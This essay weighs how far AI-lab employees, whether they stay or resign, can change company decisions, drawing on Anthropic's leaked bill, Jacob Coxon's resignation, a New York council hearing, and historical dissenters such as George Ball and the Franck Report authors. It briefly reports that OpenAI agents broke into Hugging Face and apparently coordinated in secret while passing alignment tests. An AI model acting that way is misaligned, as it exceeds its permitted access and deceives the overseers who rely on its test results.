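Many Anthropic employees may not have had the chance to object to the company's draft federal bill. Anthropic shared the draft with a few congressional offices, and a copy reached the press in October. Under the bill, the government would have had to prove an imminent risk of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The bill would also have let developers pay the evaluators who were supposed to warn of danger, as long as the pay didn't depend on the findings.

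Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden some state laws. In June, the company had said that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* notes. If staff had seen the draft, they could have quoted that sentence back to the policy team. thezvi hurried out *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* partly so that employees could look into the draft and ask questions, which suggests he thought many of them were learning about it from the news.

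Anthropic made concessions on 18 October, the weekend the text was spreading online. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised the rewrite on state laws and said it was probably time to reconsider the threshold of 50 deaths, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026). The critics Infobae names all work outside Anthropic. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, for example, objected that a judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer but not the harm to the public from leaving a dangerous model running.

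Employees may also have been pushing for changes privately. But whatever they said beforehand did not stop the draft from going to Congress, and outsiders who had the text won a promise of changes in a weekend. The promise is also limited. Wiblin points out that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate off-switches, but apparently could not halt a model themselves.

Some employees who saw the draft may simply have liked it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than a rival bill in the House. He thought someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit powers that a hostile president could abuse.

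### Who gets the credit?

OpenAI says its policy positions follow the progress of its own technology. That explanation suits the company, because admitting that a protest worked would invite more protests. Employees also have an interest in saying the protest worked, because it helps justify their decision to stay, so neither account is worth much without other evidence.

Executives may introduce a change after staff demand it, even if they would have made it anyway. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the news alarmed the staff and the executives at the same time. If the staff then demanded stricter controls and the executives introduced them, the executives might have done the same without the demand.

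Comparing the decisions that staff object to with similar ones that they don't would help show how much their objections matter. Suppose that staff object to 20 decisions over two years, and the company reverses eight of them. If the company also reverses six of 20 similar decisions that nobody objected to, the objections probably account for only about two of the eight reversals. They may account for even fewer if staff tend to object when they sense that the executives are wavering.

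Other successes never appear in the count. Ruth might persuade her manager over lunch not to skip a test, and no outsider would learn that he had considered it. An executive who expects employees to revolt over a plan may never propose it, so even Ruth wouldn't hear of it. Failures also stay hidden when employees ask privately and are refused. The public cases are therefore a poor sample, and it isn't obvious whether they make insiders look more or less influential than they are.

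Better records would settle some of this. The most useful ones would show what the company planned to do before anyone objected.

| Case | Record that would help most |
|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts | The terms each company was ready to accept before its staff wrote letters |
| State bills | Drafts of OpenAI's positions from before and after the May meeting |
| Brockman's donation | What he wrote between February and May about why he had not yet paid |
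| Superalignment | The computing power the team requested and received each month |
| Security warnings | A dated list of warnings, with the date of each fix |
| Pause pledge | Staff comments on drafts of the new policy |
| Federal bill | Who at Anthropic saw the draft before the leak, and what they objected to |

Companies will not publish most of these records, but an embedded evaluator could read them and report a few totals. At OpenAI, for instance, she could count how often the Safety Advisory Group recommended a delay and how often the chief executive agreed. These totals would reveal no secrets about any model. She would need to look at the recommendations as well as the decisions, because a lack of overruled recommendations could mean that the group never recommended a delay.

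Ruth could also give the evaluator a dated note before each important decision, stating what she was asking for and what she expected the company to do if she didn't ask. After ten decisions, the evaluator could publish how many went Ruth's way, compared with her forecasts. This would stop her from remembering only the successes, though it wouldn't prove that she caused them.

### Why companies listen, and when they might stop

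Researchers have leverage mainly because few people can do their work. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to put safety first and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

Suppose that losing a researcher would cost her company $50 million in delays and recruitment, and that granting her request would cost $20 million. The company should grant it if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that she will otherwise leave. If ten such researchers make the same request together, the company should grant it if it thinks each has more than a 4% chance of leaving. But if the request would cost $2 billion, the company would do better to refuse unless it expected to lose more than 40 such researchers.

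This fits the public cases fairly well. Maven was a small contract, the second $25 million was Brockman's own money, and OpenAI gave up little by endorsing a state bill if the bill was likely to pass anyway. Staff mostly lost on computing power and tighter security, which would have slowed the company's main business. The pattern rests on fewer than a dozen cases, but an outsider should probably expect insiders to win concessions on politics and public statements more often than on how fast the company builds.

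Safety staff are also not necessarily the scarcest employees. If the engineers who train OpenAI's next model resign, the model will be late, whereas a safety researcher's resignation may bring bad publicity but might even speed up the release. A safety team's influence therefore depends a lot on whether the engineers agree with it, or would at least be embarrassed to work for a company that ignored it.

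Employees who threaten to leave also need somewhere to go. In 2023, OpenAI's staff could go to Microsoft. A researcher who thinks every frontier developer is reckless won't solve the problem by joining another, so she has to threaten to leave the industry, which is a bigger sacrifice and harder for her managers to believe. Unvested shares also weaken the threat, because employees usually forfeit them by leaving. If OpenAI and Anthropic go public, employees will find it easier to sell their vested shares and leave. But executives will also have to satisfy new shareholders, many of whom may care more about the next release than about employees resigning over it.

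Companies could weaken their staff's leverage without meaning to. After the break-ins, OpenAI has good reasons to let fewer people see its code and research, but employees can't object to projects they don't know about. The October dismissals may also have made researchers more careful about whom they talk to. A request that would succeed with ten people behind it may fail if each is afraid to ask the others.

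Automation would probably do the most to weaken employees' leverage. If AI systems could do most of Ruth's colleagues' research, losing one of them might cost the company $5 million instead of $50 million, and winning the same concession would take ten times as many resignations. If this happens as soon as the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" fear, an employee who stays quiet now to save her influence for the most dangerous moment may have much less of it by then.

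## Are people who leave more believable than people who stay?

Much of researchers' leverage comes from the possibility that they will resign. The economist Albert Hirschman explained how that possibility works in his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation that people depend on gets worse, they can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice.

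### The threat of leaving

In Hirschman's account, the threat of exit strengthens voice because managers pay more attention to a complaint from someone who could go elsewhere. Actually leaving can weaken voice by leaving fewer people to object. Suppose a company drops a risky plan only if at least five of its safety staff object, and six are willing to. If two of them resign over one plan, the remaining four can't stop the next.

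When leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. Hirschman's original example was the Nigerian railway, which kept giving bad service even as it lost business to lorries. The customers who most wanted good service switched to lorries and stopped complaining, and the railway could survive the lost revenue because the state covered its losses.

OpenAI's staff may have become less worried about safety overall as worried employees left to found or join Anthropic. Anthropic's founders were OpenAI researchers who cited concerns about governance when they left, according to Scripps News. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because he believed in its safety efforts, according to Financial Express (2026). In a TIME interview reprinted as The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he later said that OpenAI had many more people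 who were there "just for money" or hadn't thought about the stakes. But he also said that leaks had made people at OpenAI guarded, so he may have missed some of their worry.

Loyalty, Hirschman's term for an attachment to the organisation, keeps some critics from leaving, which gives their complaints time to work. It can also delay both complaining and leaving, because someone who has given up a lot to join an organisation may not admit to herself that it is getting worse.

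Hirschman also saw that people can't always escape the harm an organisation does by leaving it. A customer who stops buying a bad toothpaste is rid of it, but an employee who resigns from an organisation that endangers everyone is still in danger. If she thinks it would behave even worse without her, she has a reason to stay, and that reason gets stronger as the organisation gets worse. She therefore can't use the argument "I must stay to prevent the worst" to decide when to leave.

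### Coxon goes and Hubinger stays

Coxon was a 27-year-old British researcher who had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic, left the industry, and posted on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to reach superintelligence first, because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

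His complaint was narrower than many of the headlines suggested. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure of the race but did not call it fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected that pressure to make companies cut corners later. He told TIME that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He was mostly making a forecast about the industry, and four months at Anthropic gave him only a little more evidence for it than well-informed outsiders had.

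Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it. In a follow-up, he said that the risk from present models was low, but that he was worried about what might come once AI systems improve themselves. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable models, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

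Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is probably the most informative thing anyone said about Anthropic that week. He runs the work, so he would know, and the remark reflects badly on his company and his team. It wasn't especially daring, since OpenAI's chief scientist had just written that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. But Hubinger, who stayed, told outsiders more about Anthropic than Coxon did.

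The two men's agreement also makes their claims somewhat more credible, because one had just resigned and the other had stayed, so they had opposite reasons to shade what they said. Suppose Ruth, who has stayed at her company, rates a model's risk at 60 out of 100, and a colleague who has resigned rates it at 65. If Ruth errs only by understating the risk and her colleague only by overstating it, the true figure lies between 60 and 65. Agreement is weaker evidence if the two share a bias. Coxon and Hubinger both came from a profession in which fear of AI is common, so their agreement is stronger evidence that Anthropic has no plan than that AI is likely to kill everyone.

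Stanciuc describes the situation as a trap in which everyone believes the risk is real and nobody believes they can stop alone. Hubinger decided that this was a good enough reason to keep working, but Coxon decided it wasn't. Hubinger's knowledge of alignment doesn't make him much better placed than Coxon to settle that question.

### What each of them risked

Coxon resigned and gave up his Anthropic shares two months before any would have vested. The timing is less significant than it sounds, because everyone who resigns with unvested shares forfeits them. Suppose he had a grant of $2 million that vested evenly over four years, except that he would get nothing until he had been there six months. Waiting two more months would have got him $250,000, but he would still have forfeited the other $1.75 million by leaving then.

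Coxon told Axios that he still has equity in OpenAI, which most of the commentary on his money leaves out. His claim that he had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation was true, but he did have a stake in one of the two companies he attacked. If anything, this makes him more credible, since he would lose money if OpenAI's value fell.

Hubinger kept his job and whatever shares he has, and he probably risked little by agreeing. An outsider who judges sincerity by sacrifice should rate Coxon well above him. But Hubinger's position matters more than Coxon's sacrifice when judging the state of Anthropic's safety work.

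### How people received them

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within about two days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits it with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. The post is very unlikely to have done that alone, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier. Coxon attributed the reaction to timing, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (2026).

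Hubinger probably helped as well. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thought Hubinger's quick agreement underscored how serious the warning was. Although Coxon attracted the attention, Hubinger's agreement made it harder to dismiss Coxon as someone who had barely arrived at Anthropic, or to say that he was exaggerating what his colleagues believed.

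Critics of Coxon mostly complained that he was vague. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and asked for specific instances of negligence. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing that wasn't public. Forlini wanted screenshots, emails, the names of leaders who should step down, and proposals for new laws.

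Some of this criticism was unfair, because employees usually remain bound by confidentiality after they resign, and Coxon could have been sued for publishing internal emails. But he could propose a law without revealing any secrets. He soon became more specific, telling TIME that the leading companies should at minimum agree not to speed up their use of powerful internal models to build the next ones.

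The people who stayed drew a different kind of criticism. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, found the replies to Coxon's warning more shocking than the warning itself, which had precedents. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he accuses Hubinger and Marks of declaring that they have no interest in stopping. Both kept their jobs, but neither says this in the posts he quotes. Newport doubts that agents built on today's language models can become superintelligent, but he thinks it reckless to give them hacking tools and let them run unsupervised for days, and he says the companies could simply stop.

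Newport's anger makes sense only if he believes that Hubinger meant what he wrote. People can therefore believe an employee who admits that her company has no plan and still lose respect for her, because they want to know why she still works there. Someone who has left doesn't face that question, which may partly explain why Coxon was received more warmly.

The Axios reporters who relayed all three warnings called them "impossible to validate or appraise", but also thought it would be reckless to ignore people who can see unreleased models. Each month, that becomes a stronger reason to listen to Hubinger and Marks over Coxon, who can no longer see those models.

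### The hearing in New York

On 5 October Coxon repeated his warning to the New York City Council. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, who was promoting a package of AI bills, had invited him, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified under subpoena.

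Coxon said that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI. He also told the council, from what he had seen at work, that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore" (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). This second claim is far more useful to a legislator than another forecast, because an embedded evaluator could check it by sampling a few hundred code changes and seeing how long anyone spent reviewing them.

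Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that he also called the companies "extremely reckless". A month earlier he had said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. The two statements are consistent if he thinks racing is reckless in itself, however carefully a company follows its own rules. But a council member who heard only the later statement might have thought he had seen Anthropic break its rules.

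Turner was more specific. He said he had sent Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, his 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures for the Pentagon deal. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, who by Turner's account had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. If this were false, Google could refute it with a few dated emails.

Kokotajlo's case shows that people who leave lose access to inside information. He left OpenAI in 2024, so when he discussed the Hugging Face break-in, he had to rely on what OpenAI and others had disclosed. He argued that the agents had coordinated in secret despite getting reasonable-looking scores on their alignment tests. The argument is strong, but anyone who had read the reports could have made it.

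Current employees testified too, for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Three of the companies had agreed to send someone after Menin's office warned that it might subpoena them. Menin asked each representative to quantify the risk of a catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). When asked about the researchers OpenAI had dismissed, Dwyer said she had not been involved and didn't know if they had lost their jobs for sharing information.

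Logan Graham heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, so he probably knew more about current models than any of the people who had left. According to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*, he told the council that getting AI wrong would have real consequences and that Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation", both things a company's press office could have written.

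Hubinger is also a current employee, and he had volunteered a number. But he was speaking for himself, while Dwyer and Graham represented their companies. Whom a witness speaks for may matter more than whether the witness has resigned when a legislator is judging how candid they will be. Menin could have asked to hear from Hubinger, or asked Graham in private what his tests had found.

### Two departures in February

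Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig left their jobs in the same week of February 2026. Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, posted a letter saying that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions at work. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving. Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics".

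Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, explained her resignation in a New York Times essay objecting to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that a business built on advertising would have reasons to use what users had told the chatbot about their medical fears and relationships to influence them. She thought OpenAI might already be giving up its principles to keep people using the product for longer.

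Sharma's sincerity is easy to accept, since he was leaving to write and study poetry and had little to gain from frightening people about AI. But his letter gave legislators almost nothing to act on. Hitzig's essay was partly a prediction, but she named a product, a business decision and a way harm could follow, so OpenAI could respond and readers could later check whether she was right.

| Speaker | Claim | How an outsider could check it |
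|---|---|---|
| Coxon (left) | Executives express fears in private that they soften in the press | Hardly at all, unless the executives admit it |
| Coxon (left) | People no longer check AI-written code carefully | Sample the companies' records of code reviews |
| Turner (left) | Google signed before its executives had finished evaluating his proposal | Read the dated emails |
| Hitzig (left) | Advertising will push OpenAI to make people more dependent on ChatGPT | Compare the product before and after, ideally with OpenAI's data |
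| Sharma (left) | Values often fail to govern actions at Anthropic | Not possible without an example |
| Hubinger (stayed) | Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence | Ask Anthropic to publish one |
| Marks (stayed) | Senior staff worry more than junior staff | Survey them anonymously by rank |

The leavers made both the most checkable claims here and the least checkable one, so resigning doesn't by itself make a person's account specific.

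### Does leaving prove sincerity?

NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* reasonably treats the shares Coxon lost by resigning as a sign that he meant what he said. But such a sacrifice supports an employee's sincerity only if she would have stayed had she thought her company was safe. Someone who leaves because she is bored, exhausted or losing an argument with her manager gives up the same shares, and she may prefer to describe her departure as a matter of conscience.

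A warning can also help a departing employee's next career. Coxon told Wired that he might produce independent commentary like "AI 2027", a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress, or work for an auditor or a transparency agency. Gizmodo observed that he would have more choices than he had the week before. None of this suggests that he planned to benefit, and as a pretraining researcher at Anthropic, he could surely have earned more by keeping quiet. But someone whose new work depends on a warning has a reason not to change her mind about it, much as she had a reason not to think badly of her employer while she worked there.

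People who leave a company may still have a financial interest in it, because they keep any vested shares. Coxon had no such interest in Anthropic because he had worked there so briefly, which is also why he knew less about the company than Hubinger did.

A leaver's knowledge goes out of date quickly because the industry replaces its models every few months. A year after resigning, she may still be a good witness on how her managers made decisions, if they are still in charge, but she will know very little first-hand about the latest model. Someone who stayed may know the model well but be unable to discuss it. Outsiders could learn more from both by asking a leaver how the company works and what to look for, then asking a current employee, or an evaluator with access, whether what the leaver described is still there.

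### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best-known study of how corporate misconduct comes to light is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had exposed each one. They credited employees with 17% of the detections, journalists with 13%, auditors with 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the responsible regulator, with 7%.

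Employees did well at uncovering fraud because they learn about it in the course of their work, while an auditor has to go looking for it. But of the employees whose names became known, 82% said that, as a result of speaking up, the company had dismissed them, they had quit under pressure, or their duties had changed significantly.

Many of these people left as a result of speaking up. The company can then call such a person a disgruntled former employee, even though her grievance began only after it punished her for the warning. An outsider should therefore find out when she first made her claim. If she emailed it to her manager six months before she lost her job, anger about the dismissal can't explain it.

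Dyck and his colleagues also found that financial rewards encouraged employees to report fraud. Under American law, a person who reports fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers. This applies to much of the healthcare industry, because the government pays many of its bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were mostly unavailable. The researchers saw little sign that the rewards led to more frivolous cases, presumably because an employee gets paid only if the evidence holds up.

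That result is relevant to one of Menin's bills, which would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of any fines the companies pay. A listener might trust a paid witness less, but an employee with a weak case has little reason to come forward if the reward depends on proof.

The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how many employees kept quiet, or how many persuaded their managers to stop before anyone outside noticed. The 82% figure is also based on few people, since 17% of 216 is about 37, and some of those never revealed their names.

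The larger difficulty is that racing to build superintelligence, unlike fraud, breaks no law, so no reward based on fines would have paid Coxon for his main warning. No investigator could have confirmed it either, whereas fraud usually leaves false accounts that investigators can compare with the real ones. Turner's emails and Coxon's remark about unchecked code are a little like that kind of evidence.

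## What happened to officials and scientists who stayed to change government policy?

Governments eventually open their archives, so historians can compare what some insiders later claimed with what they wrote and did at the time. Nobody can yet do that for the staff of AI developers.

### The wish to stay effective

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and then at the White House between 1961 and 1966, as the United States went deeper into the Vietnam War. He and several colleagues had doubts about the war. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968), published in The Atlantic during the war, he tried to explain why their doubts had made so little difference.

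One reason officials kept quiet was what Thomson called the "effectiveness" trap. An official can do good only while powerful people listen to him, and they may stop if he opposes something they badly want. So he gives way on this issue to be effective on the next. Thomson saw even rich and famous men keep quiet for this reason. The trap also discouraged officials from resigning, because anyone who stayed could hope to prevent a few bad things. A former member of President Johnson's National Security Council staff recalled in the Los Angeles Times (1993) that many of his co-workers were torn between leaving loudly, leaving quietly and staying.

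An official may think he can object forcefully only once before his colleagues stop listening to him. He should save the objection for the most important decision, but he never knows whether a more important one is coming. In a war that keeps growing, the next decision usually looks bigger, so he can have a sensible reason to hold back every time and retire without ever having objected. Ruth would face the same problem if she ignored a skipped test this year to keep her influence over a more dangerous model next year.

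The White House also used its doubters to calm critics of the war, a practice close to what critics of AI companies now call safety-washing. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations, including long meetings with outraged Quakers. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and tried and failed to add a question mark to the title.

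### How a known dissenter comforts a group

Thomson's best-known example is George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department. Once Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak at each new step in the war. They felt good about giving the case against the war a full hearing, and Thomson assumed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, but the war still grew.

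This can happen because everyone knows in advance what the dissenter will say. Johnson used to ask Ball for his case against a plan, "because I know you will". If Ball objected to 95% of bad plans and 90% of good ones, he would be only about 1.06 times as likely to object to a bad plan as to a good one, so the group would learn almost nothing from the mere fact that he objected. It would learn far more from the objection of a colleague who usually supported the war, just as people learn more from a warning by an employee who usually defends her company. The group might still have learned something from Ball's reasons, but people can easily discount a man's reasons when they think it is his job to produce them. After listening to 20 minutes of good arguments, they may feel they have weighed both sides.

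A known dissenter may also make it easier for other doubters to stay silent. Ball recalled that John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, would privately tell him that he agreed with him but that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wouldn't accept the argument. The historian Mark White argues in *George Ball's Dissent in the 1960s* (White, 2007) that President Johnson liked having one internal critic but was less pleased when Ball looked for allies.

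### Ball's defence

Ball answered this kind of criticism in two interviews for Johnson's presidential library. In *Interview I* (Ball, 1971), he said that his dissent had always been sincere. He had got up at three or four in the morning to dictate his first long memorandum against the war, working at home because he couldn't use his staff. He thought the White House had spread the story that he was a devil's advocate after a newspaper columnist found out about the memorandum. However, *Time* had reported in 1968 that Ball used the label himself.

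Ball also said that Johnson really listened, and would challenge him on page nine or page fourteen of a memorandum without looking at the text. Ball said he would probably have resigned if Johnson had started leaving him out of meetings, but "I always had my day in court". Two or three times, Johnson agreed with him and rejected a plan, then approved it a couple of weeks later. Ball said of his own influence, "I think I slowed the process." Thomson also allowed that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier.

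Ball asked for less and less in his successive memoranda. In *Interview II* (Ball, 1971), he explained that he had to concede whatever Johnson had already decided if he was to have "any credibility with my colleagues whatever". Ball considered this good tactics, but it is the trap Thomson described. His arguments still lost force, because as more troops went in, colleagues could tell him that it was too late to withdraw.

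### What the records add

White compared Ball's story with minutes, memoranda and telephone transcripts, and concluded that his dissent was "too little, too late". Ball had warned President Kennedy in November 1961 that there would be 300,000 American soldiers in Vietnam within five years, but in 25 meetings with Kennedy on Vietnam he never spoke out like that again. In August 1964 Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, which gave Johnson almost unlimited authority to fight. Ball remembered "tinkering with the language", but according to other people's accounts, he was one of its main authors.

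Ball finished the long memorandum in October 1964 and sent it to three senior colleagues, but not to Johnson, who was busy with an election. He recalled in 1971 that he had given it to Johnson's aide Bill Moyers around the beginning of January, but White dates this to 24 February 1965. Between those dates, Johnson approved the sustained bombing of North Vietnam, and Ball raised no objection in the meetings of 6 and 8 February. Ball may have misremembered by a few weeks. But in his version, the president read the case against the war before deciding to bomb, when in fact he read it afterwards.

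According to the records, Johnson also asked Ball on 19 September 1964 to act as a critic of his colleagues' plans, before Ball wrote the memorandum and before the columnist's leak. This complicates what Ball said about the devil's advocate role, because the White House didn't invent it afterwards. Ball could still have accepted the role and believed everything he argued.

Ball did argue hard from then on, especially in July 1965. In his memorandum of 1 July, reproduced in DocsTeach's *"Compromise Solution for South Vietnam" Presented to the President*, he told Johnson that nobody could assure him of victory however many troops he sent. Three weeks later Johnson authorised 44 battalions for South Vietnam, where there had been fewer than ten, according to ADST, an archive of interviews with American diplomats. Troop numbers eventually passed 540,000.

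The public heard none of this. Ball had helped get the Tonkin resolution through a Senate committee, and he supported the war in public. The American Conservative reports that the columnist Walter Lippmann criticised him for publicly backing a war he privately opposed, and that Moyers defended his decision to stay as a way to keep some leverage. Ball still didn't speak out when he resigned in September 1966. He said his resignation was "no act of conscience"; he was exhausted and needed to earn some money.

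Ball's view eventually prevailed, but by then he was a private citizen. In November 1967 Johnson consulted a group of senior outside advisers, and Ball dissented as usual but persuaded no one. The group met again in March 1968, just after the Tet offensive, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam. This time the officials who briefed them were frank about how badly the war was going. McGeorge Bundy, who had helped to lead the country into the war, told Johnson that he now agreed with Ball. Johnson was moved by men he had not expected to object. Ball thought the president was shaken most by Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had until then been "pretty much of a hawk".

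Later opinion of Ball depends on what people are judging. Times Higher Education's *Why crystal Ball failed to shine* quotes the British politician Roy Jenkins, who introduced him in 1989 as the man who had been "more nearly right on every major foreign policy issue" of the age. White judges when Ball spoke and what came of it, so both can be correct. An outsider who could have heard Ball's forecast of the war in 1965 would have been wise to believe it, but not to rely on him to stop the war.

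### Scientists who warned in secret

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, wrote a report on how the United States should reveal the weapon to the world. Their chairman, James Franck, was a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had reportedly joined the project on condition that he could give top officials his views on the bomb's use. Another of the seven, Leo Szilard, had helped start the American bomb effort in 1939.

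*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) advised against a surprise attack on Japan and suggested demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. It left open using the bomb on a Japanese target if Japan ignored an ultimatum and the United Nations and the American public approved.

The Franck Report argued against a surprise nuclear attack whether or not countries could agree to control nuclear weapons. If they could, an attack would destroy the trust that an agreement needed. If they couldn't, an arms race was coming, and the United States should delay its start to lengthen its own lead. The report acknowledged one drawback to delay, which was that the public might refuse to pay for more work on a weapon it had never seen.

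They could not say any of this in public. Their report was secret, existed in six copies, and carried a warning about the Espionage Act. They described themselves as a few citizens aware of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

The Interim Committee, which advised on the atomic bomb, had already made its recommendation when scientists began work on the Franck Report, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

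| Date in 1945 | Scientists in Chicago | Government |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | | Interim Committee recommends using the bomb without warning |
| 11 June | Franck's committee finishes its report | |
| 16 June | | Four scientific advisers see no acceptable alternative to military use |
| 17 July | Szilard dates the final version of his petition | |
| 25 July | | The army orders the bombing |
| 1 August | | The petition arrives at the War Department |
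| 6 August | | The air force bombs Hiroshima |

Franck travelled to Washington with Arthur Compton, who oversaw the laboratory. They heard that the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was away, so they left the report at his office. Compton attached a note which, by his own later account, complained that the report didn't mention the lives the bomb might save. In fact it did, though only to argue that losing the world's trust might outweigh them, so a busy reader who relied on the note would have got the wrong idea of the report.

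The original is now in the National Archives among the files of Stimson's aides, so it certainly reached his office, but there is no good evidence that Stimson or President Truman read it. A military censor read it closely enough to ink out a whole sentence and to change "million" to "thousand" where the report said how many times more destructive the bomb was than a rocket bomb. A timeline at Stanford University says that Compton took the report to Los Alamos, where the project designed the bombs, and gave copies to Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer. Those three and Compton were the four scientific advisers who saw no alternative to military use. If the timeline is right, they gave the report some consideration and rejected its advice.

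Szilard and 69 colleagues then petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms of surrender in detail and Japan had refused them. They sent the petition through official channels. Compton passed it to the army, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it for about a week before sending it to Stimson's office. Truman was in Germany at the time and almost certainly never saw it.

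The laboratory also polled 150 of its scientists in July. Only 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective. The most popular option, with 46%, was "a military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. Some who chose this may have meant an explosion over an empty bay, but an official could read it as support for destroying a city. Insiders should consider how someone who disagrees with them could quote their answers.

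Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had already left. He had joined because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up on building one, and he asked to leave. American security officers accused him of being a spy. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and left on Christmas Eve.

Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, which is what William Saunders, the former OpenAI researcher, says he would have wanted to do in the same position. Rotblat's departure is strong evidence that he had been sincere about his reasons for joining, but because he kept it quiet, it had no visible effect on the project. He did not publish a full account until 1985. The members of the Franck committee stayed and made their case in writing within the government, but they also failed to change the decision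 to use the bomb on Japan. It is hard to say that either choice did more good in 1945.

The scientists all had more influence after the bombing made the project public. Scientists from Chicago and elsewhere lobbied Congress openly and helped put atomic energy under civilian instead of military control in 1946. Rotblat spent decades bringing scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to discuss disarmament, for which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The Franck Report had predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The report's advice is harder to judge than its forecast, because historians still argue about whether a demonstration of the bomb would have persuaded Japan to surrender.

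### "To prevent something worse"

After 1945, many German officials said they had kept their posts under Hitler to prevent something worse. Their defence is relevant here for its structure. Citing it does not imply that working for an AI company is morally equivalent to serving the Nazi state.

Ernst von Weizsäcker was the senior civil servant in the German Foreign Office from 1938 to 1943. He said he had stayed to keep the peace, and later to limit the damage, and that he had to look loyal to keep a post that a real Nazi would otherwise have filled. This kind of defence is very hard to disprove, because a secret opponent would have signed the same orders as a loyal Nazi. If a prosecutor produces an order with the official's signature, he can reply that he signed it as camouflage.

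An American court at Nuremberg examined Weizsäcker's acts one at a time. The judges largely believed that he had opposed the war. They heard that he had helped get warnings to the British before it began, and foreign diplomats and churchmen spoke up for him. But in March 1942 the SS had asked the Foreign Office whether it objected to deporting 6,000 Jews from France to Auschwitz. Weizsäcker made small changes to the draft reply and let it go out without adding an objection. The judges held that his general wish to do good did not excuse this, because a man may not consent to murder now in the hope of getting rid of the chief murderer later.

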